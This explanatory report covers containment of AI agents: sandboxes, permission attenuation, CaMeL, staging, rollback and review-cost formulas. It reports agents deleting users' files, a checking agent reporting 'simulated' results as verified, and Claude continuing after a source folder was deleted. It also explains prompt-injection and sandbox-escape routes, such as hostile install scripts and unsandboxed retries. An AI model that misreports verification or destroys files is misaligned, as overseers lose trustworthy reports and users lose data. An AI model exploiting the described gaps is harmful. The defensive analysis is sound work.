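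Suppose the agent repairing the billing job installs a package with npm, a standard tool for downloading JavaScript packages. Packages can contain scripts that run during installation, so the install command may run code that neither the agent nor the user has read.

In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, the command starts without a permission prompt. Anthropic says the sandbox cut prompts by 84%. The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user has added. It can't edit some files in those folders, including Claude Code's own settings, the files a terminal runs when it opens, and the scripts that Git, a version-control tool, runs automatically. If the command could edit those files, it could give the agent new permissions or add code that runs later outside the sandbox.

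Reading is much less restricted. By default, the command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block, so users have to name the ones they want to protect.

The command has no direct route to the internet. On Linux it runs in a network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the real network. On macOS, the system by default blocks all connections except the one to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy checks each requested host's name against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Once the user allows the package registry, npm can download from it. Plain ssh and most database drivers don't use the proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. A script that tried to open the live billing database directly would therefore usually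 fail, even if it had the password.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system applies the same limits to any script or program the command launches, so they cover every process that npm starts, including the package's installation script. By contrast, Claude Code checks a permission rule against the text of the command before anything runs, and that text may reveal very little about what the command will do.

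If a sandboxed command tries to write outside its folders, the operating system returns an error. If it tries to reach a new host, it waits inside the sandbox while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. A stricter setting refuses new hosts without asking. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews the list together with the command. If the second model approves, it grants access to those hosts for that command only.

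Claude may also propose rerunning a blocked command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In bypass mode, the retry runs without a prompt, and a rule that allows the command also allows the retry. This gap is significant because many users have written broad allow rules. Users can turn off the retry, but by default Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox fails to start.

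### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If the package's installation script were hostile and the agent had file limits but no network limits, the script could read the user's login keys and send them to the attacker. It wouldn't need to write anything outside the project folder.

With network limits but no file limits, the script could add a line to the file that the user's terminal runs at startup. The next time the user opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox with full network access and could send the keys. So neither limit alone would stop the attack.

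Loosening one limit can also undermine the other. The proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program gives it, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. If the user allows a site that accepts uploads, a script may be able to upload stolen files there, and the default read access covers many files.

### A container, a sandbox or a virtual machine

Anthropic describes a different arrangement for each of its three agent products. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses the sandbox on the user's machine. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

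| | Temporary container | Sandbox on the user's machine | Sealed virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
| Files within reach | Only those in the session | Can read most of the machine but write only to chosen folders | Only the folders shared with it |
| Overhead | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a whole virtual machine |
| What the user must do | Nothing | Judge shell commands at the boundary | Choose which folders to share |

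An agent in the container can damage little, but it can also do less, because it has no access to the user's files and no workspace that lasts beyond the session. A sandbox on the user's machine is fast and works on real projects, but its processes share the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own. According to Anthropic's *secure deployment* guide, a flaw in the shared kernel could in theory let a process escape the sandbox.

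Anthropic's choice between the sandbox and the virtual machine also depended on who would answer the approval prompts. Developers can usually read a shell command, but someone preparing a sales report may not know what it does. Cowork therefore relies on a boundary that doesn't require users to approve exceptions.

Only part of Cowork's agent runs inside the virtual machine. In the first version, the whole agent ran there, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside, which it says had minimal effect on security. Local servers that give the agent extra tools also run outside, so administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

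The per-command sandbox in Claude Code has a similar gap, because the agent's built-in file tools and any tool servers run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says this sandbox isn't enough on its own for fully unattended work, and suggests putting the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or a sandbox that covers the whole process.

### Folders and credentials

Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only suits the company's old invoices, which the billing agent may need to consult but has no reason to change. Read-write without deletion suits a folder where the agent adds reports, although the agent may still be able to overwrite a file with useless content.

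The software must find where a path leads before checking whether the agent may use it. A path may include a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. If the software approves the link because it sits in a shared folder and only then follows it, the agent can reach a location the user never shared.

A credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a weaker token for each session. That token can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox similarly holds the real GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside.

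Claude Code can also mask a credential. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the user has chosen. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so masking requires an extra setting. Masking protects only against theft. A hostile script couldn't copy a masked npm token, but while it ran, it might still be able to use the token to publish a tampered package.

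### Narrower permissions, budgets and expiry dates

A company can limit an agent's reach by giving it a credential that permits fewer actions. A read-only database account cannot change an invoice, regardless of who holds the password or what the agent intended. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that can write to live data.

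Some tasks need an agent to spend money or send messages, and a limit on the amount can keep mistakes affordable. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to *m* dollars each, at most *r* times an hour, and nobody notices a fault for *T* hours. With a total budget of *C* dollars, the most it can lose is

min(*C*, *m* × *r* × *T*).

With a rate limit of 20 refunds an hour, at $50 each, a fault that lasts eight hours overnight could cost $8,000. The rate limit gives someone time to notice the fault, but a total budget of $1,000 would cap the loss even if nobody looked until Monday.

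An agent may get around a limit on individual refunds by splitting a large refund into several small credits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes attaching the rule to the ability to pay out value, whichever tool the agent uses, and escalating any action that requires that ability. Taken literally, this would send even a $5 credit to a person. A running total across refunds, credits and account changes would close the same loophole with fewer interruptions, if the system can assign a value to each.

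Permissions can also expire. In Tallam's design, each permission specifies a resource, an operation, any conditions and an expiry time. An agent that passes a permission on can make it expire sooner but not later. The billing agent could get write access to the database for ten minutes. If someone took control of the agent an hour later, that access would already have expired. Long jobs would need regular renewals, each of which leaves a record.

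*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ties each permission to one exact action, such as a transfer of a stated amount to a stated recipient. The agent can use each permission only once. In each of 100 trials of the prototype, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission led to exactly one transfer. Such permissions prevent accidental repeats and last-minute changes to the recipient. They don't establish whether the transfer is a good idea, and a person or policy still has to issue a new one for every action. Claude Code's broad allow-rules are at the other extreme.

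### Authority that can only shrink

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, which raises the question of how much authority to hand over with the work. Capability attenuation means that whoever delegates can pass on some or all of their authority but never more. Let *K*₀ be the set of things the original person may do, and let *K*₁ to *K*ₙ be the sets held by each agent or person further along the chain. Attenuation requires that, at every step,

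*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ.

The authority that counts when the last agent acts is the intersection of all the sets, after removing anything that has expired:

*E* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ.

Tallam gives the example of a bank's service agent that works for a representative, who is helping a customer. Suppose the permissions start out as follows:

- Customer A: {read A's account, transfer from A's account, change A's address}
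- Representative: {read A's account, read B's account, change A's address, change B's address}
- The agent's tools: {read A's account, read B's account, transfer from A's account}

The customer and the representative share two permissions, reading A's account and changing A's address. The agent's tools can't change addresses, so the only permission common to all three is reading A's account. The tools could also read B's account, but customer A has no right to authorise that. The tools could transfer A's money too, but the representative doesn't have permission to do so.

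These starting sets don't satisfy the subset rule, so the system trims each set at the handover. The representative then acts for A with only the two shared permissions, and the agent gets only the one, which makes the last set equal to the intersection.

Adding another agent to the chain can't increase the chain's authority, because *E* ∩ *K*ₙ₊₁ is always a subset of *E*. An attacker who takes over the service agent and has it recruit a helper with wide access still can't read B's account. This holds only if every tool checks the whole chain, because a tool that checks only the helper's own login will allow everything the helper can access.

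The intersection also can't detect a dangerous combination of permissions. A coding agent may need one permission to read secret keys, so it can configure a program, and another to publish code changes. With both, it could read the keys and then publish them. Tallam proposes taking the agent's earlier actions into account and reducing its authority as the session goes on.

Delegation limits somewhat reduce the number of tasks agents complete. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which enforced such limits on live agents, reports a drop of 8.6 percentage points in completed tasks in interactive use. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and chat tasks while attackers try to mislead them.

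### Narrowing instead of stopping

Tallam's system can respond to a doubtful step in six ways: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer or roll back. "Narrow" lets the agent continue at once with a strict subset of its authority. If *E* is what the agent may do and *D* is the part to remove, the agent proceeds with

*E*′ = *E* \ *D*,

and the system judges its later steps against the smaller set.

An agent summarising one email thread might choose a tool that can open the entire mailbox. The system could limit the tool to that thread, and the agent could still finish the summary. The system could also remove an agent's ability to send anything outside the company after it has read a confidential file. If the agent's next step was to email a supplier, that step would fail. An action therefore succeeds under narrowed authority only if it doesn't need what the system took away, and working that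 out requires a fairly good idea of what the task involves.

The five planes in the title are parts of the surrounding system. One sets what the agent may do, and the other four apply those limits to the network, logins, the device and data. All five have to change together. If the network blocks a site but the agent still has a login with full access to the customer database, the database is as exposed as before.

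The paper proposes this design but does not measure a complete system. Tallam built the part that makes decisions, which computed the right intersection for all 5,000 random delegation chains and took around 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average. The agent and the four enforcing planes were simulated, so there are no figures for how often a narrowed action would still do its job. Few existing agent systems let outside software intervene while the agent is forming a plan, which is when Tallam thinks intervention would be most useful.

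### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, limits what an agent can do with information based on where the information came from. It defends against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read.

In an example from *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3pm. One model, the planner, sees the request but not the chat messages. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract the address, and send the message. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the messages and returns an address.

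Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker has posted a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the payroll file. The planner never receives the message, so the program contains no such step. The attacker might still trick the second model into returning the wrong address for Bob. A policy that blocks addresses from untrusted messages would prevent this, but it would also block Bob's real address, which came from the same channel. The method therefore inherently sacrifices some usefulness.

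Tallam reports that in CaMeL's original evaluation, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a reduction of about one-twelfth in the number of tasks completed.

Newer tests have generally found larger reductions in task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. CaMeL's policies were switched off, so these losses come from the planning method alone. The planner must write its program before seeing any tool's output, which leaves it little room to adapt. According to *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with the older GPT-4.1 completed fewer than half of AgentDojo's tasks even without attacks.

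CaMeL also takes more computing. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per run with CaMeL, compared with 28,000 without a defence. CapLite's own method used 17,100, completed as many tasks as CaMeL and let no attacks through.

CaMeL's protection is strong, though it depends on the policies. In a separate AgentDojo-based test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Results varied widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but never on GPT-5.5, so on this benchmark CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful and no safer. The researchers caution that adaptive attacks have broken every leading model tested against them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on its own set of attacks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one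 model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The few attacks that still succeeded against Peters-Gill and colleagues' agents exploited delegation. One agent put text from an untrusted web page into its instructions to another agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. Sending the instructions and the data separately stopped all of these attacks, but lowered performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Attenuation wouldn't have been enough, because the second agent may misuse authority it legitimately has.

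Similar protection may be possible while blocking less of the agent's necessary work. *Ajar* (2026) compares defences by how much unnecessary authority they leave open and how much of the necessary authority they allow. With Claude Sonnet 5, CaMeL gave the agent all the authority it needed in 37 of 92 tasks. Another defence did so in 82 tasks and left slightly less unnecessary authority open overall, but it left open 25 of 609 possible attacks, compared with 16 for CaMeL.

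### Fixed limits and limits that tighten

Before an agent starts, an operator can list the folders or network addresses it may use, or set a budget. These limits apply to every action, including ones that look harmless, so they work even if nobody detects a danger. But whoever sets them has to predict what the task will need.

Tests of tool filtering show how much this prediction matters. Before the agent starts, a model reads the task description and removes the tools that seem irrelevant. Three papers from late 2026 tested AgentDojo's version of this filter with different models and tasks: *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, *NOMOS* and *The Same Zero*.

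| Source | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with tool filtering | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | 67.1% | 69.7% | 6.5% |
| *NOMOS* | 79.2% | 58.3% | 11.8% |
| *The Same Zero* | 86.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The same technique didn't reduce the agent's usefulness in one test but eliminated most of it in another. The last row covers only banking tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but a company would still have to test a fixed limit on its own work before relying on it.

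Deciding what to allow at each tool call can prevent fewer tasks from being completed. *NOMOS* checks every call against written policies. It lowered the task completion rate by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 20.8 for tool filtering, and stopped every attack from achieving its goal. Each method had only 48 runs, so the difference is six runs. The policies are still fixed rules, and none of these tests included limits that tighten only when an action looks uncertain.

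Limits of that sort would leave most actions alone, but they would depend on something noticing the dangerous ones. Let *h* be the share of harmful actions that a detector flags, and suppose that flagging an action shrinks its blast radius from *B* to *B*′. The bound on expected harm is then

*p* × [*h* × *B*′ + (1 − *h*) × *B*].

In the earlier database example, a correction has a 1% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, or $500 if it runs on a copy. Running every correction on a copy lowers the bound to $5. If only flagged corrections run on a copy and the detector flags 90% of the bad ones, the bound is $104.50, of which $100 comes from the bad corrections it misses, but most good corrections reach the live database without delay.

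A system can also start with tight limits and loosen them for a particular action, as Claude Code's auto mode does with network access. If a model reviews every request, wrongly approving one does as much harm as failing to flag it would have. Starting with tight limits helps with actions that nobody knew to review. When the hostile script inside an npm package tries to contact its author's server, Claude won't have listed that server among the hosts it needs, so the proxy refuses the connection even if nobody has recognised the script as hostile.

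## How can an action's effects be held back or undone?

A sandbox limits what a command can reach, but some work eventually has to change a live database or send something to a customer. Software can still stage such a change, holding it back until a person or an automated check accepts it. It can also let the change happen and roll it back if it turns out to be wrong.

The email drafts, separate code branch and database copy in the billing example are all forms of staging. Another is a dry run, in which a service reports what a request would do without carrying it out. A dry run is usually the weakest form, because the service only predicts the result and the live data may change before the real request arrives.

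Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for using both undo and damage confinement with language-model agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code beforehand. But letting the action run first is reasonable only if the user can undo it or the possible damage is small. Their system therefore offers undo where it can and limits the possible damage elsewhere, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. They accepted that checking afterwards doesn't suit everything. With an audit report, for example, it may be better to check the process.

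GoEX needs a matching undo action for each action. Developers can supply a list of such pairs, or a language model can write the undo action. For file and database changes, GoEX can first test a model-written pair in an isolated container. For calls to outside services, it records whether each undo worked, so the model should be wrong at most once about each kind of call. Patil and colleagues, who built GoEX, didn't measure how often its undo actions succeeded.

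### Snapshots, version control and compensation

A snapshot records the state of files or running programs so that software can return to it later. With copy-on-write, the snapshot and the live version share data until something changes, and the system then keeps the old version of only the part that changed. Snapshots work well inside the agent's own environment, but a company can't take a snapshot of somebody else's server.

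Version control tools such as Git keep a history of files, and most coding agents already use one. But Git tracks only selected files in a project, and often not the ones that hold passwords. Git also stores this history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared Git with their own staging system in 15 trials where an agent had to recover from a bad step. After Git's restore or reset command, a median of 73 file differences remained, and the agent's work couldn't continue properly in any trial. Also deleting untracked files raised the number of successful recoveries to 12. The other three failures came from a task that had changed file permissions, which Git didn't restore. The staging system recovered in all 15 trials.

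Many outside services offer no snapshots or history, so the only way back is a second action that reverses the first. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987, pairs every step *T*ᵢ of a long task with a compensating step *C*ᵢ. If the first *k* steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs

*C*ₖ, *C*ₖ₋₁, …, *C*₁.

Undoing a series of actions works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If an agent created a customer account and then an invoice for it, the invoice has to be removed before the account.

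*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensation. Before a database update, it saves the old values of the affected rows. It then runs the update and records which rows were touched. These steps form one transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. To roll back, Planarian stops the agent's sandbox, reverses the database changes from newest to oldest, and restores the files and running programs from a snapshot. The agent keeps its record of the failed attempt, so it can try something else. Planarian rejects any database request it can't compensate.

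This added only 1% to 3% to the time that system and database administration tasks took. But the prototype handles compensation only for databases, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a clerk has corrected a row in the meantime, writing back the old value would erase the correction. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that work in parallel, since cancelling one agent's task must not undo another's work.

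Other successors to GoEX differ mainly in how they produce the compensating steps. According to *POLAR* (2026), the 2025 system SagaLLM has a language model write them while it plans the task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a special undo agent to reverse. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) records which steps depend on which, so that a failure rolls back only the steps it affects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) works backwards through a log instead of leaving recovery to the model. On complex benchmark problems, it was faster and about 1.5 to 8 times more token-efficient. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that SagaLLM can undo an action only if a compensating step exists, a limit that applies to compensation generally.

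### Updating a record, reserving stock and sending an email

Suppose a customer orders 40 chairs for a new office. An agent updates the customer's delivery address, reserves the chairs and emails a delivery date. A final check then shows that the agent had opened the record of a different customer with the same name.

| Step | How to hold it back | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
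| Update the address | Save it as a pending change | Write back the old address | Parcels already on their way to the wrong place |
| Reserve 40 chairs | Check the stock without reserving any | Release the chairs | Sales lost while the chairs were unavailable |
| Send the email | Keep it as a draft | No real reversal; the agent can only send a correction | Whatever the recipient read and did |

A saga would release the chairs and then restore the address, but it has no compensating step for the email. The agent should therefore do the two reversible steps first and send the email only after the final check, so that if the check fails, everything done so far can be undone. The reservation shouldn't also wait for that check if another buyer might take the chairs in the meantime.

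*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) automates this arrangement. It runs reversible steps immediately. It holds an email, tells the agent that it is queued, and sends it only when the whole group of steps is ready to become final. If the task fails, Atomix discards the email and runs compensating actions to undo the other steps.

One test of Atomix used 500 emails that should never have gone out, for instance because a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated data. Atomix sent none of them. A saga that didn't hold emails back sent 400, and restoring a checkpoint and trying again sent 200. Every method delivered another 500 emails that were supposed to go out. Two other methods that held emails back also sent none of the bad ones, so the benefit comes from holding the message rather than from anything specific to Atomix.

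When the researchers deliberately misclassified email, Atomix let out 300 of the 500 emails, so the protection depends on people labeling each tool correctly. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both happen or both don't. If an email goes out and a payment then fails, the customer still has the email. Holding an email in a queue also blocks an agent that needs the customer's reply before it can continue.

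### Which actions can be reversed?

Tallam proposes classifying actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. Correcting a database entry is compensable if nobody has acted on it yet. A hotel booking with a cancellation fee is partly compensable, because cancelling it doesn't recover the fee.

A sent message isn't compensable, because its main effect is on the person who reads it. Patil and colleagues give deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, but that works only if nobody has read the message. A follow-up correction may reduce the harm, but it is a new action. Leaked secrets have the same problem. A company can replace a stolen password to prevent further use of it, but it can't retrieve what the thief has already copied, and it can't replace a leaked customer list.

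How easily an action can be undone can depend on preparation and timing. Deleting an email is permanent if no copy exists, but Patil and colleagues suggest that the software could save one first. A company can easily release chairs it has reserved, but only until the lorry leaves the warehouse.

Even a fully reversible change can do harm before anyone notices it. If a mistake costs *h* dollars an hour and goes unnoticed for *T* hours, the loss is

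*h* × *T*,

however quickly the software can reverse it. Suppose an agent accidentally lowers the price of a chair by $20, and the company sells 15 an hour. After six hours the company has lost $1,800. Restoring the price takes a second and recovers none of it, unless the company is willing to cancel its customers' orders.

Errors that surface late are also harder to reverse because other work builds on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In the 88 runs where they could measure the timing, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible failure was two-thirds of the run. Restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored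 agents would have carried it forward again. A language model made these judgments and no person has checked a sample of them, so the exact numbers could easily change. None of the runs changed an outside system, where rollback is hardest.

A restored agent may also repeat an action that rollback didn't reverse, such as a payment. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request, so that the bank can recognise a duplicate. But an agent writes a new request each time, and if the second differs slightly from the first, keys derived from the two may not match.

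### Reports of agents damaging files

The best evidence on how often people can recover from an agent's mistakes comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which first appeared in April 2026. The paper draws on 290 public reports about 13 agent products, mostly from GitHub and dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 158 confirmed incidents, 49 demonstrations of an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

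Agents overwrote files in 44% of the incidents and attacks and deleted them in 39%. The remaining 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but instead deleted the user's home folder, which "~" also stands for.

Among reports where it was clear how much could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% were still unaware, typically because an attack had quietly copied their passwords. We can't use these shares to estimate how often agents damage files, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute.

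User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving them individually, and 31 involved the uninformative prompts described earlier. Six reports involved both, so the lack of individual approval was the only problem with review in 74. The study therefore provides more evidence about people switching prompts off than about people misjudging them. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports and errors by the model to 168, and many reports had several causes.

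YoloFS is a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store. The agent sees the changed file, but the original stays as it was until the user commits the session, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user for approval before the agent opens a sensitive path, whatever command the agent uses.

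The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks and accepted the changes as normal in the other 3. In one of those 3, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder, and Claude mentioned the deletion but carried on.

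The originals were still safe in all 11 tasks, because YoloFS was holding the changes for the user. But no people took part, so nobody knows whether users would have rejected those last three changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file much easier to spot than in ordinary work.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's interruptions from an average of 0.9 per task to 0.4. Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex, which asks when a command has to leave its sandbox, also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task. These averages leave out the final review because they count only interruptions that stopped the agent. Each task was a single operation, such as copying a file. YoloFS might prevent more interruptions in a long session, where one decision about a folder can cover many commands.

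YoloFS barely slowed file operations. It doesn't stage database changes or emails, so an agent that changes databases or sends emails would also need something like Planarian or Atomix.

### One review of a finished change

Staging lets a person review the combined result of many commands instead of approving each one. Cordon keeps file changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. Chen and colleagues ran it on 45 tasks that each contained a risky effect. When the reviewer approved everything, Cordon requested 45 approvals in total. The tasks were short, averaging fewer than four model calls even without Cordon, so the test doesn't show how well a single review would work after several hundred commands.

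Looking at the whole task can also reveal problems that no single step shows. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but the message may now contain the key. Cordon records which earlier results went into each output, so it can trace the message back to the log. It stopped all 45 risky effects before they became final, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences. The perfect score is less surprising because the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for.

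A single review is useful only if it shows what will change. It should list the files the agent added, edited, renamed or deleted. It should also show the old and new values for a database, and the full text and recipients for an email. YoloFS also lists the files the agent tried to open and couldn't, along with any permissions that changed during the session. Deletions and changes outside the project should probably come first, because they are easy to miss among two hundred routine edits.

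The reviewer also needs the original request. In the three tasks where Claude accepted the damage, the list of changes was accurate, but it was unclear whether the user had wanted them. A user who asked for a deployment would probably object to losing the source folder, but a colleague who saw only the list might not.

Comparing a system before and after an action can miss what happened in between. If a script copies a password into a temporary file, uploads it and deletes the file, the comparison may show no change. The reviewer would also need a record of outgoing connections, although by then it's too late to stop the upload.

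Warnings from earlier in the task can disappear in the same way. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. A reviewer who read only the finished answer would have had no reason to doubt it, so failed tests and stated doubts should appear next to the result.

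The live data may also have been updated while the change was waiting, so a person who approves yesterday's comparison could overwrite corrections made since. Atomix cancels a waiting change if the data behind it has been altered in the meantime. When four simulated agents tried to cancel and modify the same orders, they made nearly five conflicting changes per run without any safeguard and none with Atomix.

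People reject plans far more often than single commands, so they might read one finished change more carefully than fifty prompts. None of these experiments tested that with real reviewers, and a large change takes time to read. The available choices probably matter too. YoloFS lets the user commit a session, abort it or leave it for later, so someone who finds one bad file among forty good ones may be tempted to accept them all.

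## Which actions should be restricted, and which should wait for a person?

Sandboxes and staging can hinder legitimate work or leave some danger, while a review takes time and catches only some harmful actions. One way to choose between restriction and review is to compare how much harm, disruption and delay to expect under each, for each kind of action.

### The expected cost of each choice

Let *p* again be the probability that an action is harmful, and let *H* be the cost of the harm if the action runs with full authority. Under restriction, a share *s* of that harm is still possible. The restriction also has a probability *q* of stopping legitimate work, which costs *L* when it happens. The average cost of restricting is therefore

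*p* × *s* × *H* + *q* × *L*.

A review costs *c*, and *r* is the reviewer's catch rate, so the average cost of escalating is

*c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*.

Restriction is better when

*p* × *s* × *H* + *q* × *L* < *c* + *p* × (1 − *r*) × *H*,

which is the same as

*q* × *L* − *c* < *p* × *H* × (1 − *r* − *s*).

The left side is the extra cost of restriction when nothing harmful is going on. The right side is the extra harm that restriction prevents. If a restriction costs less than a review and leaves less harm possible than the reviewer would miss, it is the better choice no matter how likely or large the harm is. If it costs more and leaves more harm possible, the action should wait for a person.

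The stakes matter only in the mixed cases. Suppose a review costs $3, a restriction costs $1 on average in lost work, the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, and restriction leaves 30% of the harm possible. The two choices cost the same when the expected harm, *p* × *H*, is $10. With a 1% chance of harm, the company should restrict the action if the harm would cost less than $1,000 and escalate it if more.

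A poor reviewer can reverse this. If the reviewer catches only 14% of harmful actions, and an expensive restriction costs $20 in lost work but leaves only 10% of the harm possible, the company should restrict when *p* × *H* is above about $22 and escalate below that. It should then restrict the most dangerous actions, even though most companies would want a person to look at those.

Many actions need neither a review nor a restriction. A review is better than simply allowing the action only if *p* × *r* × *H* is more than *c*, and a restriction is better only if *p* × (1 − *s*) × *H* is more than *q* × *L*. Reading a public web page will rarely meet either condition.

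### Putting numbers on the terms

The probability of harm is likely the hardest term to estimate, because harmful actions are rare. A company can count past incidents for each kind of action, but finding none doesn't mean there is no risk. If 1,000 package installations have caused no trouble, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of trials). A model's risk score can be used to rank actions, but a score of 40 out of 100 can't be read as a 40% chance of harm unless somebody has checked the scores against outcomes.

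A company can estimate *H* from the cost of repairing similar incidents. If a rare loss could bankrupt the company, an average is misleading, and a firm cap on the possible damage makes more sense than comparing averages.

One can estimate the share *s* by examining what the agent can still reach, and preferably also by running deliberately harmful scripts inside the sandbox. The billing agent's database correction could do $100,000 of damage on live data and $500 on a copy, so its *s* is 0.005.

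Planted errors give an estimate of *r*, as in the tests by Anthropic (13.6%) and Yan (59.6%). The cost *c* should include the reviewer's time, the delay to the agent, and the harm from wrongly refusing a good action. Two minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour costs $3, before counting any delay.

To estimate *q*, a company can rerun past tasks under the restriction and count how many no longer finish. The loss from each failure, *L*, depends on what the agent does next. If it asks a person, *L* is roughly the loss from an ordinary escalation plus the wasted attempt. With a failure rate of 10%, trying the restricted version first would then avoid nine reviews in ten.

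### A reviewer who tires

The formula treats the reviewer's catch rate, *r*, as fixed, but it may depend on how many requests the agent has already sent. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets worse with each request and looked for the safest share of actions to escalate.

Turan wrote 125 actions for a coding agent and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions that should be blocked. The set was deliberately difficult and included disguised deletion commands, ambiguous steps such as installing a package, and harmless commands that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. A guard program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold.

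With a reviewer who made no mistakes, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, because the guard could catch the dangerous actions only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Turan counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times worse than an unnecessary escalation, and the result depends partly on that choice.

It is also unclear which actions a reviewer should stop. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Some of this disagreement arose because the instructions gave the three reviewers different attitudes to risk, so the kappa is weak evidence of how much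 real reviewers would disagree.

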